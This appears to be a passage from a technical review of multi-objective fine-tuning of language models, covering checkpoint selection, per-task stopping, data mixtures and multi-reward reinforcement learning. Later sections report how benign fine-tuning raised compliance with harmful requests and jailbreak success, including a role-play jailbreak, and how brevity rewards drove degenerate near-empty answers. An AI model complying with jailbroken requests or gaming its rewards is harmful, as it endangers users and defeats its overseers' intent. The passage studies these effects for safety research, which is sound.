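Corrado and colleagues chose checkpoints by accuracy rather than by these benchmarks or the validation loss. Their training data consisted of pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability. The losses for different tasks were often on different scales. If one loss is 2.0 and another is 0.2, a 10% fall in the first cancels out a doubling of the second when they are added together. Accuracy always runs from 0 to 1, which removes the difference in scale. However, it doesn't measure how good the model's own answers are, and the average can still hide a decline on one task.

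Their rule also allows for noise. They saved a checkpoint every half pass through the data, put an interval of one standard error on either side of each checkpoint's accuracy across all tasks, and took the earliest checkpoint whose interval overlapped the best checkpoint's. Taking the earliest one favours objectives that get worse with training and works against slow ones that have yet to improve.

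The rule can also allow a large decline in one task. With three tasks of 500 held-out pairs each and accuracies of about 70%, the standard error of the average is 0.012, so the intervals overlap if the averages differ by less than about 0.024. One task can then be seven points below its level at the best checkpoint if the other two are unchanged. Corrado and colleagues' printed formula for the combined standard error omits the division by the number of tasks. If they applied it to the average as printed, the interval in this example would be three times as wide and the task could be 21 points lower.

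A selection rule can choose only from the checkpoints that the run saved. In one experiment, Corrado and colleagues removed a limit that stops training on an example once the model's loss is as low as a specialist's. By the first save, after half a pass through the data, the loss on the code data was already below the specialist's, so every saved checkpoint came from after that point. The chosen checkpoint solved 48.6% of the problems in one programming benchmark, down from 49.9% before training. Corrado and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, although the score on the other programming benchmark rose from 50.5% to 53.7%.

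Other selection methods need fewer labelled examples, but they don't give more influence to an objective with a small weight. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes a label-free signal that favours the checkpoint whose answers most often match the most common answer across all checkpoints. This would count against an early checkpoint that still had an ability most of the later ones had lost. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) scores a checkpoint by the average reward on the hardest prompts, for example the hardest 3%, from the training steps just before it. If that reward is a weighted sum, the same weights apply to the score.

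### Stopping each task separately

A developer can instead give each task its own stopping rule, which removes the task from the training mix once its performance stops improving. This accommodates tasks that learn at different speeds. But training on the remaining tasks keeps changing the shared parameters, so performance on the removed task gets worse, as in catastrophic forgetting.

*12-in-1* (2019) trained one network on 12 datasets that combine images and text, using a rule called dynamic stop-and-go that lets stopped tasks restart. A task stops when its validation score has improved by less than 0.1% over two passes through its data, and resumes when the score falls 0.5% below its best. A stopped task still gets an update every few steps.

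These occasional updates didn't keep every task steady. On RefCOCO+, a fairly small dataset in which the network has to find the object that a phrase describes, validation accuracy dropped sharply while the task was stopped. The supplement to *12-in-1* compares different gaps between the updates of a stopped task. GQA, in the last column, is a dataset of questions about images with ten times as many training examples as RefCOCO+:

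| Updates for a stopped task | Average over 12 tasks | RefCOCO+ | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step (no stopping) | 68.52 | 73.09 | 58.93 |
| Every 4th step | 69.08 | 73.25 | 60.12 |
| Every 8th step | 69.15 | 73.56 | 59.69 |
| Every 16th step | 68.90 | 73.17 | 59.70 |

Stop-and-go raised the average by about half a point, which is a small gain, and the table gives no error margins. It also helped GQA more than RefCOCO+ at every gap, perhaps because large datasets tended to stay active for longer, with less competition from stopped tasks. These results are weak evidence that the rule protects small tasks. The comparison also omits simpler versions of per-task stopping, in which stopped tasks get no updates at all.

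*MAGPIE* (Horych, Wessel and colleagues, 2024) combines two remedies in a network that learns 59 tasks related to media bias. The tasks share most of the network, but each has its own output layers. With head-specific early stopping, a stopped task no longer updates its output layers, but its gradients still update the shared layers. With resurrection, a stopped task resumes training when its validation loss starts to rise.

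In a test on 20 randomly chosen tasks, both methods lowered the average loss by 5% and its variance across training set-ups by 85%. The lower variance suggests the results depended less on other training choices, such as how the losses were scaled. But an average over 20 tasks doesn't show whether any one of them got worse, and Horych and colleagues call the test preliminary. A language model assistant usually has no separate output layers, so head-specific stopping would amount to not stopping the task at all. Resurrection would be easier to apply to such a model.

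*Transforming Vision Transformer* (2025) lets tasks converge at different times and keeps the finished ones in the weighted sum through an added loss. It saves what the network has learned about each converged task, and the added loss trains the network to preserve it. The weight on this loss is the reciprocal of the task's own loss, so tasks with lower losses get larger weights.

### A floor for each objective

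A developer can limit how far each objective falls by setting a minimum score for it. The developer then discards every checkpoint that misses any minimum and uses the weighted score only to rank the rest. With a minimum of 0.5 on the second objective, the checkpoint with scores of 0.80 and 0.60 ranks above the one with 0.90 and 0.40, whatever the weights. The developer can also apply the minimums during training, by ending the run when a score falls below its minimum or by returning to the last checkpoint that met them all.

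The choice of floor also depends on the baseline. In the opening case, a floor at the starting value would have allowed the whole later decline in accuracy. A floor slightly below the best score so far would have detected the decline, but noise inflates the best score, so this floor would tend to be too strict. Stop-and-go uses a threshold of this kind, but it responds by training the task again, so its results don't show how well ending the run would work.

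Noise matters more for a floor than for a weighted score. A small weight shrinks both the noise and the real changes in an objective, while a floor applies to the unweighted measurement. Suppose a model answers 95% of prompts safely and the floor is 93%. A check on 200 fresh prompts will put the model below the floor about 8% of the time by chance, and over 20 checks the chance of at least one false alarm is about 80%. Requiring two failures in a row cuts this to about 10%, but it also delays the response to a real decline. With 2,000 prompts per check, false alarms nearly disappear, but running 20 checks on five objectives then means generating and grading 200,000 answers.

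A floor on one objective can also halt progress on the others, because crossing it ends the whole run. In the compatible pair, an upper limit of 0.2 on L₂ would end training at time 1.45, with the total at 0.063, although both losses would have reached zero if training had continued. A limit of 0.25 would let the run finish, since L₂ peaks just below it, but a developer would have to know the peak value in advance to choose that limit.

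Returning to an earlier checkpoint restores performance on the lightly weighted objective without ending the run, but continuing with the same weights would probably repeat the decline, so something else has to change too. Koh and colleagues, for example, return to the best checkpoint for the dataset that overfits first and then train without that dataset, but performance on it can then get worse again.

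## Supervised fine-tuning of assistants on mixed tasks

Developers of open language models usually train on every dataset in a fine-tuning mix for the same number of epochs. Among the recent models that Koh and colleagues list, OLMo 3 and Qwen2.5 were trained for two epochs on every dataset and Magistral for four. Only Nemotron-4 differed, with one epoch of code and then three of general data. Koh and colleagues measured how much performance is lost when training stops at the same point for every dataset. In their results, one model got slightly worse at mathematics while its average score rose steeply.

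### Ten datasets with different best stopping points

In one study, researchers mixed ten question-answering datasets, two on mathematics and the rest on science, medicine, common sense and language. Each dataset supplied 1,800 examples, so the shares were equal by example count, though probably not by token count. They trained six models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters for ten epochs and measured accuracy on each dataset's validation questions every quarter of an epoch.

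Qwen3 8B reached its highest accuracy on AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra word problems, after 1.25 epochs, and on SciQ, a set of science questions, after 2.75 epochs. Some datasets showed no overfitting after ten epochs. The best single stopping point for all datasets also varied by model, from 0.5 epochs for Qwen2.5 0.5B to 9.75 epochs for OLMo 2 1B.

A simple remedy is to record when each dataset peaks in one run, then train again from the start and drop each dataset at its recorded peak. But dropping a dataset removes its gradient from the sum, which changes the path of the parameters and may move the other peaks. To test this, Koh and colleagues trained on all ten datasets until the first one peaked, then continued from that checkpoint in two branches, one with all the data and one without the dataset that had peaked. The best stopping points of the other nine datasets differed between the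 branches by 0.91 epochs on average.

Their method, mSFT, therefore searches for the peaks again after every removal:

1. Start from the base model with all the datasets active.
2. Train on the active datasets for a fixed budget, which was three epochs in the main experiments, and measure accuracy on each of them every quarter of an epoch.
3. Find each active dataset's best checkpoint in this stretch of training, and pick the dataset whose best checkpoint came earliest.
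4. Remove that dataset and return the model to that checkpoint. If every active dataset did best at the very end, remove nothing and continue from there.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no datasets are left, then keep the checkpoint with the highest overall accuracy.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the ten benchmarks and six models:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 27.1 |
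| One dataset after another | 59.7 |
| Ordinary SFT | 61.9 |
| Data shares set in proportion to each dataset's peak time | 62.1 |
| Data shares adjusted during training (DynamixSFT) | 62.1 |
| Dropping single examples once the model has learned them (IES) | 62.5 |
| Loss weights adjusted to even out learning speeds (CoBa) | 63.1 |
| Dropping each dataset at a peak found in one earlier run | 63.4 |
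| mSFT | 63.7 |

The simple remedy beats ordinary SFT by 1.5 points, compared with 1.8 for mSFT. Although the peaks move by almost an epoch, using the old ones lowers accuracy only slightly, probably because accuracy is fairly flat around its peak. The 0.3-point difference could be noise. When Koh and colleagues repeated the comparison between mSFT and ordinary SFT on Qwen2.5 3B with three random seeds, mSFT's lead varied between 0.6 and 1.0 points. CoBa, which keeps every dataset in the mix and changes only the weights, still achieves two thirds of mSFT's gain.

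With the three-epoch budget, mSFT used 37% more compute than ordinary SFT. With a one-epoch budget, it used about half as much compute as ordinary SFT on the four smaller models and still improved accuracy.

Accuracy on removed datasets usually fell between their removal and the final checkpoint, but on average the benefit of avoiding overfitting was larger.

In Qwen3 8B, the training loss sometimes dropped sharply just after a dataset was removed. Koh and colleagues suggest that gradient conflict had been holding back learning on the remaining datasets. A simpler explanation may be that the removed dataset had an above-average loss, so removing it would lower the average even if the model had not changed.

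### A small fall in mathematics

The possible case of drift is Qwen2.5 7B. The table compares the model before training with the checkpoints that had the best average:

| Benchmarks | Before training | Ordinary SFT | mSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and knowledge (4) | 4.0 | 74.5 | 73.6 |
| Common sense and language (4) | 8.4 | 84.2 | 86.5 |
| Mathematics (2) | 68.0 | 66.5 | 70.0 |
| Average of all ten | 18.6 | 76.8 | 78.0 |

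Under ordinary SFT, the average rose by 58 points while mathematics fell by 1.5 points from its starting value. The fall is weak evidence of drift. All the published scores are consistent with a validation set of 200 questions per benchmark. If that is the size, the fall is a net six questions out of 400, and the standard error of each mathematics score is more than two points. Guessing would score about 25% on four-option questions, so a score of 4% suggests that the untrained model was not giving its answers in the expected form. Much of the 58-point gain probably came from learning that form.

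Among the other five models, the mathematics score also fell in Qwen2.5 0.5B, from 26.2 to 24.2 (and to 23.5 under mSFT), but it rose in the remaining four. The average over all six models rose only from 47.6 to 48.0 while the other scores improved greatly, which is a milder problem than a decline.

Because the ten shares were equal, the experiment provides evidence about the choice of stopping point but little about what happens to a dataset with a small weight. It also lacks runs on mathematics alone, which would show whether the other eight datasets reduced performance on mathematics. Koh and colleagues used the same validation questions to choose checkpoints and to report results, which makes every method look somewhat better than it is. This may favour mSFT most, since mSFT also uses these questions to decide when to remove each dataset.

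### Conflict and forgetting in the same experiment

An older study has the missing runs on single datasets. Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, trained LLaMA models on school mathematics, programming and general conversation, both separately and together. They also trained in stages. The first two score columns for each model give the percentage of problems solved, and the conversation score is a grade out of 10 from GPT-4:

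| Training | Maths, 7B | Code, 7B | Conversation, 7B | Maths, 33B | Code, 33B | Conversation, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each dataset alone | 49.1 | 18.4 | 5.88 | 57.9 | 26.8 | 6.63 |
| All three mixed | 47.5 | 14.6 | 5.76 | 56.7 | 18.9 | 6.07 |
| Code, then maths, then conversation | 31.4 | 15.9 | 5.72 | 47.3 | 24.8 | 6.73 |
| Code and maths mixed, then conversation | 32.6 | 15.2 | 6.02 | 44.2 | 24.4 | 6.43 |
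| The same, with 1/256 of the code and maths data added to the last stage | 41.9 | 17.7 | 6.08 | 56.4 | 25.0 | 6.73 |

The second row shows conflict between objectives in a weighted sum. Mixing the datasets lowered all six scores compared with training on each dataset alone. The next two rows show forgetting, because code and mathematics have no weight in the last stage.

Conflict between tasks and forgetting affect different abilities. In the 7B model, mixed training lowered the mathematics score by 1.6 points, while sequential training lowered it by 17.7. In the 33B model, mixed training lowered the code score by 7.9 points and sequential training by only 2.0. The 7.9-point drop amounts to 13 of the code benchmark's 164 problems, and the 13B model wrote slightly better code after mixed training than after training on code alone. A developer who switches from sequential to mixed training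 to prevent forgetting may therefore lose some performance to conflict instead.

Keeping just 1/256 of the code and mathematics examples in the last stage recovered more than half of the lost mathematics score in the 7B model and almost 90% of it in the 33B model. This fits the earlier account that when a model starts near its best on an objective, even a small weight on that objective begins to oppose the decline once the loss has risen.

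### Changing the proportions

Dong and colleagues also varied the ratio between conversation data and specialised data (mathematics and code), keeping all of one kind and using between 1/256 and all of the other. Conversation scores hardly changed with the amount of specialised data. When the amount of conversation data varied, mathematics scores hardly changed but code scores fluctuated. They conclude that the ratio matters little and the amount of data matters more.

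This is an imperfect test of the weights because every run made three passes through its data. Adding conversations reduced the share of mathematics in each step but also added steps, so the model still trained on each mathematics example three times. In a run of fixed length, a smaller share would have meant fewer mathematics examples.

Whether mixing helped depended on the amount of data. When Dong and colleagues used 1/256 of each dataset, training on the mix generally worked better than training on each dataset alone, but when they used all the data, it generally worked worse. For the 7B model, the change happened between 1/64 and 1/16 of the data. Some of the conflict arose between datasets that covered the same skill in different styles. The conversation data also contained code and mathematics, and removing those examples (23,000 out of 86,000) reduced the conflict.

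*Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 660,000 tokens each of general instructions, mathematics and code, then changed one amount at a time to between a third and three times that size. For each domain it fitted the validation loss with the formula

L = C(N + T)^(−β) + E

where N is the number of tokens from that domain, T is the help from the other domains expressed as extra tokens, and C, β and E are constants. For mathematics β is only 0.043. By the fitted formula, cutting the mathematics data to a third raises the mathematics loss by only about 1%.

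The formula is less informative about conflict between domains. With the fitted values, T is positive and grows with the amount of other data, so under the formula other domains can only help. The fit for each domain was also based on varying only that domain's data, so it could not have captured any harm from the others. A separate comparison in the same work did vary the other data, and more instruction data reduced the prediction error on mathematics and code as well.

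Other recent experiments mostly report gains from changing the data proportions. *DomainPilot* (2026) raised the share of software data by 15% and of tool-use data by 25%, and reduced the share of chat by 8%. A programming score rose from 23.2 to 27.0 and a tool-use score from 54.5 to 58.1. General knowledge also improved, from which the paper infers that chat had been over-represented. But a knowledge test is weak evidence of conversation quality, the ability most at risk from the cut. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a higher share of code improved performance on most tasks, and mathematics was the most sensitive to the ratio.

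Extra data also helps some domains more than others. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) added 220 examples from engineering and law to a fine-tuning set. Performance on engineering improved substantially when more of the examples came from engineering, but performance on law improved only slightly when more came from law.

These experiments were designed to find mixtures that work well, so they are unlikely to show how bad a poor mixture can be. In *DPI*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) do treat decline as a common problem. They call it the seesaw effect, where improving one task may make another worse. They fine-tuned a model on each task separately, found the parameters that changed most, and froze those parameters while training on later tasks. This worked better than mixing the tasks or training on them in ordinary stages, which suggests that some of the interference comes from tasks overwriting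 the same parameters.

### Abilities that have no weight

Many fine-tuning runs include no data for some abilities that the developer wants to keep. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) found that fine-tuning on one domain alone greatly improved performance in that domain but severely damaged general abilities. Adding the general data used to fine-tune the base model preserved knowledge, reasoning and chat abilities, with little effect on the gains. In *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), mathematics data caused code formatting problems, and adding code data largely solved them.

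Safety often has no term in the loss either. A developer who fine-tunes an assistant on harmless data may assume that it will still refuse harmful requests. Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues tested this assumption in *Multitask Mayhem* (2024; published in 2025 as *Multitask-Bench*), using GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 harmless examples of summarisation, code, translation or classification. Then they gave it 205 harmful prompts, about 50 each for writing text, writing code, translating and classifying, and had GPT-4o judge whether the model complied.

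The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that each model answered, as a simple average over the four kinds of prompt:

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 11 | 37 |
| Summarisation | 40 | 11 | 36 |
| Translation | 48 | 13 | 54 |
| Classification | 37 | 16 | 48 |
| Code | 51 | 18 | 71 |
| Code, plus safety data for text only | 17 | 4 | 50 |
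| Code, plus safety data for all four tasks | 5 | 2 | 8 |

Training on code did the most damage in all three models, and training on summarisation did almost none. The larger effect on Llama may come partly from the training settings, since Jan and colleagues trained it with a much smaller batch size and updated only a small set of added parameters.

The average hides large differences between kinds of prompt. After training on code, Llama complied with 90% of the harmful code requests, up from 39%, and with all of the harmful translation requests, up from 29%. But no model, before or after fine-tuning, complied with more than 4% of the requests to write harmful text. A safety test made up only of requests for harmful text would have missed nearly all of the decline.

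By the definitions above, this is forgetting, not drift, because safety had no weight. In the last two rows of the table, safety has some weight, with safety examples equal to 20% of the task data. If there were 200 safety examples for 1,000 task examples, they made up one sixth of the combined data. After training with the existing safety dataset, which covers only requests for text, Llama complied with 60% of harmful code requests and 74% of harmful translation requests, both higher than before training.

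If safety counts as a single objective, it drifted from the start despite its substantial weight. But refusing to write harmful code can also be treated as a separate objective from refusing to write harmful text, one that had no weight and was forgotten. The second description seems more useful, because the same amount of safety data, spread across all four tasks, cut Llama's compliance with requests for harmful code to 14% and for harmful translation to zero. However, Jan and colleagues built that dataset around the same four tasks they tested, so it might not work as well for other kinds of request.

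With the extra safety data, the share of harmless prompts that the models answered usually fell by no more than four percentage points, but it fell by about 12 points for Gemini after summarisation and after translation.

### Longer training and different losses

Jan and colleagues used one small amount of data per task. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens and compared six fine-tuning methods on the same tasks. Each method, which the paper calls an objective, is a whole training loss or a way of preparing the data. After training, the researchers applied five jailbreaks, which reword a harmful request to get past a model's refusals.

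The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B after training on school mathematics, averaged over the five jailbreaks and all the training budgets:

| Method | What it adds to ordinary training | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Nothing | 8.5% |
| DPO | Learns from pairs of answers, with unsafe answers among the rejected ones | 9.1% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Marks prompts as safe or unsafe | 9.5% |
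| Inoculation prompting | Openly asks for bad behaviour in half of the training prompts | 10.1% |
| KL penalty | Penalises moving away from the starting model | 11.5% |
| ORPO | Combines SFT with a comparison of safe and unsafe answers | 6.8% |

The 95% confidence intervals are between 1.0 and 1.6 points on either side.

The methods were about equally robust at 25,000 to 50,000 tokens but differed at larger budgets, most clearly between 200,000 and 400,000 tokens. In a comparison of five models, the results at 25,000 tokens depended mainly on the model, and by 400,000 tokens the training method had begun to matter more. One would expect this if safety starts near its best value, where small parameter changes do little damage. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, because it did not measure the curvature of a safety loss.

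Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that SFT and DPO become vulnerable fastest, but their averages only partly support this. SFT has the second-lowest rate in the table, and the KL penalty has the highest. The steep rise under SFT is clearest with one jailbreak, which asks the model to play a character that ignores all rules. On the other three datasets (engineering, law and cybersecurity), all the methods averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%, with overlapping intervals. The strongest evidence that the choice of method matters is therefore ORPO's result on mathematics.

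ORPO also uses a weighted sum that includes safety. Its loss adds a comparison of safe and unsafe answers, with a weight of 0.05, to the ordinary SFT loss. That small weight may explain why ORPO held up better in long runs, although DPO also used unsafe answers and did not do as well. ORPO learned mathematics more slowly. At 800,000 tokens it solved 60.0% of the problems and 8.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 73.5% and 9.3% for inoculation prompting. The 0.6-point gain in robustness may be noise, and it is too small to justify losing 13.5 points of accuracy.

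Besides robustness to attack, Vennemeyer and colleagues measured another untrained property, how often the models agreed with statements typical of narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. Agreement rose clearly at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens under SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting, but not under ORPO or the KL penalty. The KL penalty had the worst average against jailbreaks on mathematics, but it was among the best methods for keeping the model's apparent personality stable. Scores for truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed mostly level under all the methods.

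Ordinary capability tests can also miss such changes. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, compliance with harmful requests rose fourfold in some combinations of training and test languages, and these changes did not track general capability scores. An evaluation in English alone could therefore pass a model that had become much less safe in another language.

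## Reinforcement learning of assistants with several rewards

Reinforcement fine-tuning often applies several rewards to the same answer, so its objectives can conflict more directly than the datasets in a supervised mix. The most systematic evidence comes from Lu and Jiang's study, described in the opening case, which used nine models, six datasets and nine ways of setting the weights. Companies that train large assistants describe similar problems but give far fewer numbers.

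### Six datasets, all with a brevity reward

Every dataset in the study combines brevity with one or two other objectives. Brevity is scored against a running average, as in the opening case. Simple rules compute all the rewards except harmlessness, which a toxicity classifier scores, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain most of the results.

The table shows how the other objectives changed on five of the datasets when all the weights were equal. Coverage is the share of a reference summary that the model's summary reproduces, and faithfulness is the share of the model's summary that also appears in the reference. Helpfulness is just a word count, capped at 120.

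| Dataset | Objective | Start | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | Correct answer | 0.020 | 0.500 | 0.359 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Correct answer | 0.080 | 0.900 | 0.848 |
| MBPP (short programs) | Passes all tests | 0.565 | 0.565 | 0.424 |
| XSum (news summaries) | Coverage | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.054 |
| XSum | Faithfulness | 0.155 | 0.869 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | Harmlessness | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
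| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 0.390 | 0.722 | 0.717 |

The program and summary results count as drift under the strictest baseline, because both objectives ended below their starting values. Programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and summaries from 44 to about 4. A four-token summary can score well on two of its three rewards, brevity and faithfulness, while leaving out almost everything in the article.

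We can learn little about safety from the safety dataset, because harmlessness was already at its ceiling and the classifier detects toxic language, so it could miss a polite answer to a dangerous request. Every dataset also includes brevity as an objective, so the study is mostly about how brevity affects the other objectives.

### How often accuracy fell

Lu and Jiang compared the weighting methods most fully on MATH-500. They trained three small models with each of the nine methods and with COVER, their own method, which raises an objective's weight when its covariance with the update is low. They then applied their interference test, with its 15% threshold, to each of the 30 runs.

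Nineteen of the 30 runs met the test, and accuracy was the objective that fell in all of them. Eighteen were on the two Qwen2.5 models. Of the ten runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the one with fixed equal weights met the test.

These counts are a little less precise than they look. Each combination of model and method was run only once. In one of the 19, accuracy fell by only 0.04 and the other objectives hardly changed. When Lu and Jiang repeated the comparison with GRPO, they gave the number of runs with interference as 21 in the text, but the counts in the matching figure's caption add up to 20. With either count, the pattern across models was the same.

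More elaborate methods also failed, so fixed equal weights were not the main problem. On the two Qwen2.5 models, eight of the nine existing methods lost at least 0.10 from their peak accuracy, and the ninth, PAMA, hardly learned anything.

The methods also gave very different results on IFEval, a dataset of prompts with instructions that a program can check. The training objectives were the share of instructions followed, helpfulness (measured by word count, up to 150) and brevity. Before training, the model scored about 0.50 on instructions and 0.75 on helpfulness.

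| Method | How it sets the weights | Helpfulness | Instructions | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Keeps them fixed and equal | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| Dynamic | Adjusts them during training | 0.718 | 0.707 | 0.899 |
| Lagrangian | Raises the weight of a secondary objective that is below a set minimum | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.582 |
| Tchebycheff | Favours objectives far below their best score so far | 0.000 | 0.241 | 1.000 |
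| PAMA | Applies MGDA's idea to rewards instead of gradients | 0.969 | 0.258 | 0.068 |
| MGDA | Makes the combined gradient as short as possible | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 |
| GradNorm | Evens out gradient lengths, allowing for each objective's progress | 0.921 | 0.675 | 0.772 |
| Nash-MTL | Solves a bargaining problem over the gradients | 0.628 | 0.674 | 0.961 |
| FAMO | Evens out the objectives' rates of progress | 0.998 | 0.485 | 0.987 |

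Training with Tchebycheff ended in one-token answers, and training with PAMA ended in answers of the maximum length. MGDA and FAMO maximised the word count but improved instruction following little or not at all.

Accuracy on MATH-500 also fell most with MGDA, ending 0.42 below its peak on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base. This may be partly because MGDA uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients. If two gradients are at right angles and have lengths of 4 and 1, their weights are 1/17 and 16/17, and the objective with the shorter gradient accounts for 80% of the update. An objective that has almost reached its maximum often has a short gradient, so MGDA can put most of the weight on something the model has already learned.

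Fixed weights had a strong effect on IFEval. When Lu and Jiang raised the weight on helpfulness from 0.33 to 0.45, the helpfulness score rose from 0.715 to 0.954. The instruction-following score fell from 0.693 to 0.626 but stayed well above its starting value. The brevity score rose slightly even though its weight fell from 0.33 to 0.25. This is possible because each run compares its answers with its own past average, so brevity scores from different runs don't measure the same thing.

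### Training on each objective alone

Accuracy could have fallen simply because reinforcement fine-tuning is unstable. To check, Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each MATH-500 objective separately. The first section used the accuracy-only run as a baseline. The other two runs help to show which objective did the damage:

| Rewarded objectives | Accuracy | Clarity | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
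| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Brevity only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equally weighted | 0.359 | 0.992 | 113 |

Accuracy also fell from its peak when trained alone, but by less than half as much, so instability explains only part of the fall.

Brevity is the more likely cause of the rest. The model trained on accuracy alone already wrote clear answers 89% of the time, so the clarity reward required little beyond what accuracy training provided. Training on clarity alone did lower accuracy, but that model's answers ran almost to the limit of 1,024 tokens, which the brevity reward prevents in joint training. The results for programs also suggest that brevity is the cause, because the pass rate still fell with brevity as the only other objective.

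The starting weights were equal, so they can't explain why accuracy was the objective that got worse. Differences in the spread of the rewards don't obviously explain it either. All three rewards were 0 or 1, and late in training nearly every answer was clear and short but only about a third were correct, so accuracy had the largest spread across the whole test set.

Accuracy differed from the other objectives in how much longer it takes to learn, as the first section suggested. Slow learning alone would make accuracy rise more slowly, but here it fell. The fall also requires a conflict between accuracy and brevity, which exists if some problems take more tokens to solve than the brevity reward allows.

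This control covers one small model and one dataset. The programs and summaries have no matching run, so unstable training could have caused some of those declines.

### Why some models kept their accuracy

Larger models showed the same split between families. Lu and Jiang trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on MATH-500 or on a set of algebra problems:

| Model | Accuracy | Baseline |
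|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 0.67 to 0.51 | Early peak |
| Llama3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.50 to 0.38 | Start |
| Ministral-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.74 to 0.51 | Start |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 0.23 to 0.19 | Start |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH-500 | 0.31 to 0.80 | Start |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, algebra | 0.49 to 0.95 | Start |

Size therefore doesn't prevent drift. Drift also depends heavily on the random seed. Three runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Base with fixed equal weights, differing only in their seeds, reached similar peaks of about 0.66, but by step 210 their mean accuracy was 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.17.

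To explain the differences between models, Lu and Jiang study when training on the total score can get stuck. They use the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition,

½|∇V|² ≥ μ(V* − V)

where V is the expected total score on a prompt and V* is its best possible value. If μ is positive, the gradient can vanish only when V has reached its best value, so training can't stall earlier. If μ is small or negative, training may stall at a poor solution that favours the easy objectives. Their estimate is

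μ = (1/2B) [ s γ p/(1 − p) − 2Bσ_max ]

Here p is the probability that the model gives the best-scoring answer, s is that answer's score, and B is an upper limit on all scores. σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest sensitivities of the model's outputs to its parameters, and γ grows when the gradients from an answer's tokens reinforce one another. On this account, a model is at risk if it rarely gives the best-scoring answer or if its token gradients cancel out.

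The difficulty is that this μ can never be positive under the theorem's own assumptions. One of them is that every token's probability is at most 1 − ε, for some positive ε. An answer of L tokens then has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^L, from which it follows that

p/(1 − p) ≤ (1 − ε)/(εL)

Up to a factor very close to 1, γ is at most ε√L σ_min. Multiplying the two limits shows that the first term in the bracket can't exceed Bσ_min/√L, which is always smaller than the 2Bσ_max subtracted from it. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee convergence for any model, and it can't distinguish Qwen3 from Qwen2.5. Lu and Jiang regard it mainly as an explanatory framework, because some of its terms require too much computation for a real language model.

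Answer length suggests a simpler explanation. Qwen3-8B-Base still used about 650 tokens per answer at the end of training, while the other four large models' answers had shrunk to about 100. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, answers shrank to about 210 tokens in the only run with interference. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, Tchebycheff and Lagrangian finished with the highest accuracy, and their answers were three to four times as long as COVER's. So models tended to keep their accuracy when their answers stayed long. This doesn't explain why Qwen3's answers stayed longer under the same rewards.

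### When the covariance gives no warning

By the covariance law from the section on single steps, an objective gets worse if the answers that do well on it tend to have low total scores. Lu and Jiang checked this against their training logs. They averaged each objective's covariance with the total score over the whole run and calculated the share of training prompts on which that covariance was negative.

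They present helpfulness on IFEval as a case where the sign of the covariance predicted a decline, but the evidence is weak. The covariance was negative on 42% of prompts, but the law depends on the average covariance, which was slightly positive. The score fell by 0.04, which is about as large as the variation between runs (0.03).

In other results, the sign of the covariance did not match the change in the objective. On the safety dataset, helpfulness rose from 0.39 to 0.72 although its average covariance was slightly negative. The covariance may have been positive while helpfulness was rising and negative afterwards, which an average would hide. The pass rate on programs fell by 0.14 although its covariance was negative on none of the prompts, to three decimal places. Coverage on XSum fell by more than three quarters although its covariance was negative on only 2% of prompts.

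For the programs, the covariance could not have been negative. Both rewards are 0 or 1 and both weights are one half, so a program that passes its tests scores at least 0.5 and one that fails scores at most 0.5. The average score of the passing programs is then at least as high as that of the failing ones, whatever the model writes.

Mathematics has three such rewards, so a negative covariance is possible but unlikely. A correct answer scores at least 1/3 and a wrong one at most 2/3. The covariance is negative only if wrong answers score higher than correct ones on clarity and brevity combined, by more than one full reward on average. Once nearly all answers are clear, clarity adds almost nothing to that gap, and brevity can add at most one.

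A covariance that is never negative therefore doesn't show that the objectives were compatible. With equal weights and yes-or-no rewards, the idealised update can barely lower accuracy, so the decline must come from something the law leaves out.

Prompts on which every sampled answer is wrong are one possible source. On these prompts, only the other rewards shape the update, and accuracy's covariance is zero, which doesn't count as negative. If the model learns from them to write less, it may also write less on prompts that it could have solved with a longer answer. One could test this by measuring how an update on these prompts changes accuracy on the others.

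### When to stop

The best stopping time for accuracy depends heavily on the task and the starting model, even with the same kind of rewards:

| Run | Course of the objective at risk |
|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base | Accuracy peaks near step 30, then falls |
| MATH-500, instruction-tuned version | Accuracy peaks within 200 steps, then falls below its start |
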